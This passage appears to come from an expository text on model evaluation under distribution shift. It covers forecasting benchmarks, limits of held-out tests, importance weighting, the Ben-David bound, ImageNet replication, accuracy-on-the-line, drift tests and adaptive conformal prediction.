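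No statistical analysis of one survey can fully separate chance from missing information, because an unmeasured cause looks like chance in the data. A low R² therefore shows how well these methods predict outcomes from these variables, not how predictable lives are in principle.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

AI systems can forecast many social events much better than chance. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests the probabilities that models give for events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In results the institute published in October 2025, the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. A system from the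 British company Mantic finished eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, in summer 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

These results are compatible with those of the Fragile Families Challenge. Tournament questions often concern the coming weeks or months, and forecasters can read the latest news, whereas the challenge involved predicting outcomes six years ahead. Many tournament questions also have a likely default, such as a leader staying in office. A single forecaster's answer rarely affects the event, so performative feedback is usually weak.

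### When a held-out test validates too little

Tournaments test forecasts against events that anyone can later observe, but many systems make predictions about cases whose outcomes nobody will record. Nickel (2024) argues in *No Free Delivery Service* that the usual method of testing on held-out data is often invalid in such cases.

Nickel's main example is a film recommender. Its data contain ratings only for films that people chose to watch and rate, and a few popular films and active users account for most of the ratings. If the aim is to predict every user's opinion of every film, a held-out set of recorded ratings comes from the wrong distribution. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving rare cases more weight, but Nickel proves that no such correction works if the data are also too sparse.

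Suppose two numbers describe each user's taste, a for action and b for romance, and a film's rating is the sum of the numbers for the genres it contains. If a user has rated only one film, which contains both, and gave it 4 stars, then a + b = 4. Their rating for a pure action film could still be 4, 2 or 0. A second rating, of a film with a different mix, would determine both a and b. If taste has k dimensions, each user needs to have rated at least k films, and those films need enough ratings too. Here k is the rank of the table of all opinions.

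The share of users with enough ratings falls quickly as tastes become more complicated. Nickel calculated it for numbers that match Book Crossing, a collection of book ratings:

| Dimensions of taste | Users with enough ratings |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

He also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. All of them reproduced the known ratings almost exactly, but for half of the unknown ratings, the largest disagreement between tables was more than 77% of the full range. The problem affects groups unequally. At rank 60, the data were enough to validate predictions for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

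Collecting more data in the same way hardly helps, because most new ratings again come from active users and popular films. In one of Nickel's examples, which has 10 million items, reaching a randomly chosen item once would take at least 2 × 10²¹ observations on average. He recommends collecting the missing cases deliberately. He applies the same argument to question answering by language models, because people write far more about some subjects than others.

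The theorem shows that a test cannot guarantee accuracy on all cases, but the model may still be accurate. The theorem treats every table that fits the data as equally likely, while real tastes may be more regular. A recommender that only has to rank films a user might watch also needs far less than the whole table. Nickel accepts that ordinary tests remain valid for cases like those in the data.

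### Are people too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the difficulty of modelling people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and the mental abilities that depend on it.
2. This is a complex system. It keeps evolving, its behaviour depends on context, and it isn't ergodic.
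3. No mathematical model, whether people write it or a computer learns it from data, can represent such a system well enough to emulate it.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models, so artificial general intelligence is impossible.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher William Rapaport (2024) disputes step 3. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that nobody could develop a better kind of theory. He also disputes the standard in step 1, arguing that a machine may not need a perfect model of human cognition to be intelligent.

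The appeal to ergodicity in step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a model can learn the bias of a coin that is picked at random once and then flipped repeatedly, even though that process isn't ergodic. Constant change is a more serious obstacle because it limits how long a model stays accurate, but people can still retrain the model.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue in its full generality. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, people judged it to be the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat is far from full generality, but it is more open-ended than the narrow kind of dialogue that Landgrebe and Smith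 thought machines could handle.

High scores in mathematics are less relevant to the argument, because mathematical rules don't change when people respond to them. No one has emulated a brain, so the narrow claim in step 3 remains untested. The progress of language models weakens step 1, since they acquired many abilities without an accurate model of the brain. Human-level intelligence doesn't require predicting people accurately either, because people can't reliably predict next month's share prices or what a child's life will be like in six years.

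## Estimating the error under distribution shift

A held-out test measures a model's error on the distribution that supplied the test cases. People who want to use the model elsewhere often have plenty of new inputs but few or no new outcomes. The new inputs may be enough to correct the old test result after a covariate shift, but not after a concept shift, because they don't show how the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

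### Reweighting the old cases

Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones. At the hospital that supplied the test data, 80% of patients are under 60, so the error is 8%. At a second hospital, 20% are under 60. If the hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, we can estimate the error at the second one without new diagnoses. We count each younger test patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times and each older one 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, which gives an estimated error of 17%.

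This method is importance weighting. Let q(x) be the probability of input x under the old distribution, p(x) its probability under the new one, and L(x) the model's average error on that input. A covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged, so

new error = Σ p(x) L(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] L(x)

The last sum is an average over old cases, each weighted by w = p(x)/q(x). Developers can use the same weights to train a model for the new distribution.

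Unequal weights make the error estimate less precise, even when the cases are independent. The weighted cases give about the same precision as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted ones, so 1,000 patients from the first hospital are equivalent to about 308.

The loss can be far greater in high dimension. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work through a case with d independent normal inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean of one input moves from 0 to a, its weight is exp(ax − a²/2), and the average squared weight is exp(a²). The weights of independent inputs multiply, so n examples are worth n/exp(da²). For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every input:

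| Inputs | Distance between old and new centres | Worth of a million examples | Best accuracy at telling old inputs from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 914,000 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 407,000 | 68% |
| 100 | 3 | 123 | 93% |

The shift in each input is small, but 100 such shifts put the new centre three standard deviations from the old one. Few old examples lie that far out, so about 1,350 of the million carry half the total weight. Maia Polo and Vicente also restate a known error bound for weighted training in these terms. The bound grows as the square root of exp(da²), a square root that equals 90 for 100 inputs.

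Limiting the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies a related remedy, penalising the average squared weight, by showing that this average controls the variance of the weighted error.

Weighting the training examples can't estimate the error on kinds of input that the training data lack. If the films contain no 90-degree swings, q(x) is zero for those swings and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is undefined. Giving small swings more weight can't show how large the model's error is on wide ones.

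Low-dimensional structure can reduce the loss of effective examples, because d is the number of independent directions, not the number of recorded variables. If 100 inputs are really 10 quantities recorded ten times each, a million examples still have an effective sample size of 407,000. But if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface and the new inputs fall slightly off it, the two distributions don't overlap and the weights are useless.

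Dropping irrelevant inputs also helps. If the outcome and the model both depend on only one of the 100 inputs, we need weights for that input alone. In experiments on ten data sets, Maia Polo and Vicente selected relevant inputs before estimating the weights. Decision trees trained this way systematically beat trees trained with all the inputs, often even when the latter used the true weights. The test favoured selection somewhat, because the researchers had added inputs of pure noise to most of the data sets. In real data, dropping an input that affects the outcome can turn a covariate shift into an apparent concept shift.

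### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows the rule to change as well. For every classifier h in a chosen class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½D + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ

The old error is the one that an ordinary held-out test estimates.

D measures how much the old and new inputs differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in this class. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. ½D is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair, measured on the available samples. Calculating D requires no labels.

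The square root term allows for sampling error in D, where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and v is the VC dimension of the class. With v = 100, m = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.22. With the same m and δ, it exceeds 1 for a class with a VC dimension in the millions, so the bound guarantees nothing about the error.

The last term, λ, accounts for concept shift. It is the smallest total of old and new error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Suppose 20% of everyone's email is newsletters, which other users mark as spam but one new user wants to read. The new user's email has the same distribution as everyone else's, so D is zero. But a filter that was perfect for the others is wrong about 20% of the new user's messages. Any single filter misclassifies each newsletter for either the new user or the others, so λ is 0.2. If the new user had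 disliked newsletters too, λ would have been zero but the unlabelled messages would have looked the same, so estimating λ requires labels from the new user.

A large λ doesn't always indicate concept shift, since the class may be too limited to contain a rule that works on both distributions. A more flexible class makes λ smaller but D larger. The networks trained on one basin of the Duffing oscillator are an extreme case, because so many rules agree on the observed basin and disagree on the other.

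A few new labels can be more useful than any of these corrections. If the error is about 10%, then 400 randomly chosen new cases with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points, regardless of the number of inputs or the kind of shift. New labels also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the new labels receive a share α of the weight in the training error, the mismatch between the distributions distorts that error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), where D is now the true value rather than a sample estimate.

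### Remaking ImageNet

The bound caps the increase in error that a shift can cause but doesn't predict the actual increase. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of about as small a shift as the researchers could arrange. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures with images from the same sources. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

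Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new test images were slightly harder. Developers had tuned models on the old images for years, but if the drop had come from fitting those particular images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the models kept almost the same order, and new accuracy on ImageNet was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so models with higher old accuracy tended to lose less.

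In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy to how Recht's group had selected the new images. Recht's group matched them to the old ones by the share of annotators who accepted each image's label, estimated from about ten people per image. With so few annotators, some ambiguous images will get a high share by luck, and the new images came from a pool with many ambiguous ones. When Engstrom's group showed the images to 40 new annotators each, the average share was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5.

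So most of the drop had an ordinary cause, but the models' accuracy still depended heavily on a difference that the test set's creators had tried to remove and did not realise was still there.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on many shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy after the shift against its accuracy before, on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts the models fell close to a straight line, whatever their architecture, size or training time:

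| Shift | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the remade test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| the same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

A high R² means that a model's accuracy on the old distribution predicts its accuracy on the new one, but the drop between them can still be large. Researchers also need labels from the new distribution to fit the line.

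The relation did not hold for tumour detection in tissue samples from an unseen hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one, so the first score could not be used to predict which of them would remain accurate. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging.

The line can even slope downward, so that models with better accuracy before the shift do worse after it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause this. Collecting more data can strengthen the effect, because the models then memorise more wrong labels.

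Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the line appears on popular benchmarks because these don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen and other co-authors found coherent subsets of standard test sets on which the line doesn't hold, although it holds for the whole set. Their method searches for such subsets, so it shows that they exist but not that a typical user will encounter one. Still, a line fitted to pooled cases doesn't reliably predict accuracy on a particular group of them.

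### Large pretrained models

A single score still doesn't predict how a model pretrained on broad data will perform under shift. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 86.0% on one out-of-distribution test set and 49.7% on another, where random guessing gives 50%.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compared DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, with a linear model at detecting fake news. On a random split of the data, the transformer had the higher F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms), at 0.9993 against 0.9905. On documents from a different distribution, its balanced accuracy was 0.61, where chance is 0.5, while the linear model's was 0.95. Choosing by the random-split scores would have favoured the transformer, which generalised worse because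 it had relied more heavily on a shortcut.

Larger models seem to do better under distribution shift mainly because they are more accurate on ordinary data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on gradual changes to pictures and found that larger models lost less accuracy. But size no longer helped after the study controlled for accuracy on unchanged pictures. In one family of models, the remaining correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.36.

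Progress across generations of language models is partly predictable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best benchmark score attainable with a given amount of pretraining computation. They fitted these limits to earlier models and tested them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that scored within the limits differed from the expected share by less than two percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so the earlier estimates became too low.

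### Splitting data by time or place

A random split puts similar cases in the training and test sets, so it hides any shift between groups. In an early handwriting competition, the training digits came from US census workers and the official test digits from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on held-out census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed the two sources to make MNIST, which gave a fair test for identically distributed data but removed the shift.

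Holding out the latest period, or a whole hospital or region, puts such shifts back into the test. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured what splitting by time adds to the evaluation of language models. They trained a separate model with 411 million weights on web text from each year. The models did worse on text from years further from their training year, and predicting later text from earlier text was harder than the reverse. Part of this drift reflects how the text was gathered, since the largest yearly change coincided with an expansion of the web crawl in 2017.

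They then scored 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks. Predicting a model's next yearly score from its most recent one reduced the average error by about a third, compared with using the average of all its past scores. With monthly scores the reduction was about a fifth, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was 45.1%. Whether scores rose or fell over time depended on the task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on later years of a news question benchmark but worse on later years of a scientific citation benchmark.

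These gains are for the next period of the same benchmark. A time split can reveal only shifts that have already begun, and, as Nickel's argument about film ratings implies, it can't validate predictions for cases that hardly appear in any period. Testing on one held-out hospital also doesn't show how a model will perform at another.

### Agreement between models

Measuring how often two models agree requires no new labels. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they agree less often on new inputs, their accuracy has probably fallen too.

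Real models make related errors, so researchers calibrate the error estimate. They plot how often many pairs of models agree on new inputs against how often they agree on old ones, and fit a line. They assume that accuracy follows the same line and use it to predict each model's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on old ones.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including this one, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. Most methods did well on artificial damage such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial damage, so the methods looked more dependable than they are.

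Agreement between models is no guide to their error when they share a shortcut. Two classifiers that judge animals only by the photograph's background would agree every time, even when the background misleads them both. Agreement also can't detect concept shift, because a change in the correct answers doesn't affect whether two models agree.

### Tests for drift

A drift test checks whether new inputs differ from old ones, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues show that the classifier's error rates on old and new inputs give a distance similar to D. This distance is 2 minus twice the sum of the two error rates. With 100 normally distributed input variables whose means each shift by 0.3, the best such classifier is right 93% of the time, so the distance is 1.73 out of a possible 2.

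Detecting a shift doesn't show whether it harms the model's predictions. With a million old and a million new cases, a test will reliably flag an input whose mean has moved by 0.005 standard deviations, which would hardly affect most models. Other shifts do harm that no test of the inputs could flag, as with the user who wanted newsletters.

Available measurements also suggest that unfamiliarity is a weak guide to error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 models on radar images and used each model's internal activity to classify test images as familiar or unfamiliar. The share classified as familiar correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the image collections, at 0.30 to 0.36. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a detector called GRAM ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones about 90% of the time, but it scored 50.03%,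 about the same as guessing, at identifying which familiar images the classifier got wrong. These detectors assess single images, so the results are only indirect evidence about tests that compare whole samples.

### Prediction intervals that adapt

Conformal prediction gives a range for each outcome instead of estimating the average error. To get 90% intervals, we run the finished model on 999 held-out cases, sort the absolute errors, and take the 900th smallest as the half-width. The error on a new case from the same distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so the outcome will lie inside the interval at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, but its intervals will be wide.

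The coverage guarantee can fail after a shift. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval has a half-width of about 1.64. If the standard deviation then doubles, intervals of that width contain only 59% of outcomes. Importance weights can correct the half-width after a covariate shift, but the effective sample size again shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows.

If outcomes arrive regularly, the half-width can adapt to them. In one simple version, we add 0.9γ to it after every miss and subtract 0.1γ after every success, where γ sets the speed. Over T forecasts,

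(misses − 0.1T) γ = final half-width − initial half-width

because each side is the sum of all the adjustments. As long as the half-width stays within fixed limits, the long-run miss rate must therefore approach 10%. This requires no assumption about the process, so it covers concept shift as well.

The formula also estimates how many extra misses a shift causes. When the standard deviation doubles, the correct half-width rises from 1.64 to 3.29. With γ = 0.1, the method makes about 16 more misses than the 10% target while it adjusts, so 1,000 forecasts include about 116 misses, compared with about 411 for fixed intervals. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the width fluctuate more afterwards.

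The 10% miss rate is an average over time, so long runs of misses are still possible. A weather service could meet the target with intervals that are too wide on calm days and too narrow in every storm. The method also requires each outcome to be known soon after the forecast. It suits electricity demand, where the true value is available within hours, but it would not have helped with the Fragile Families predictions, whose outcomes came six years later.
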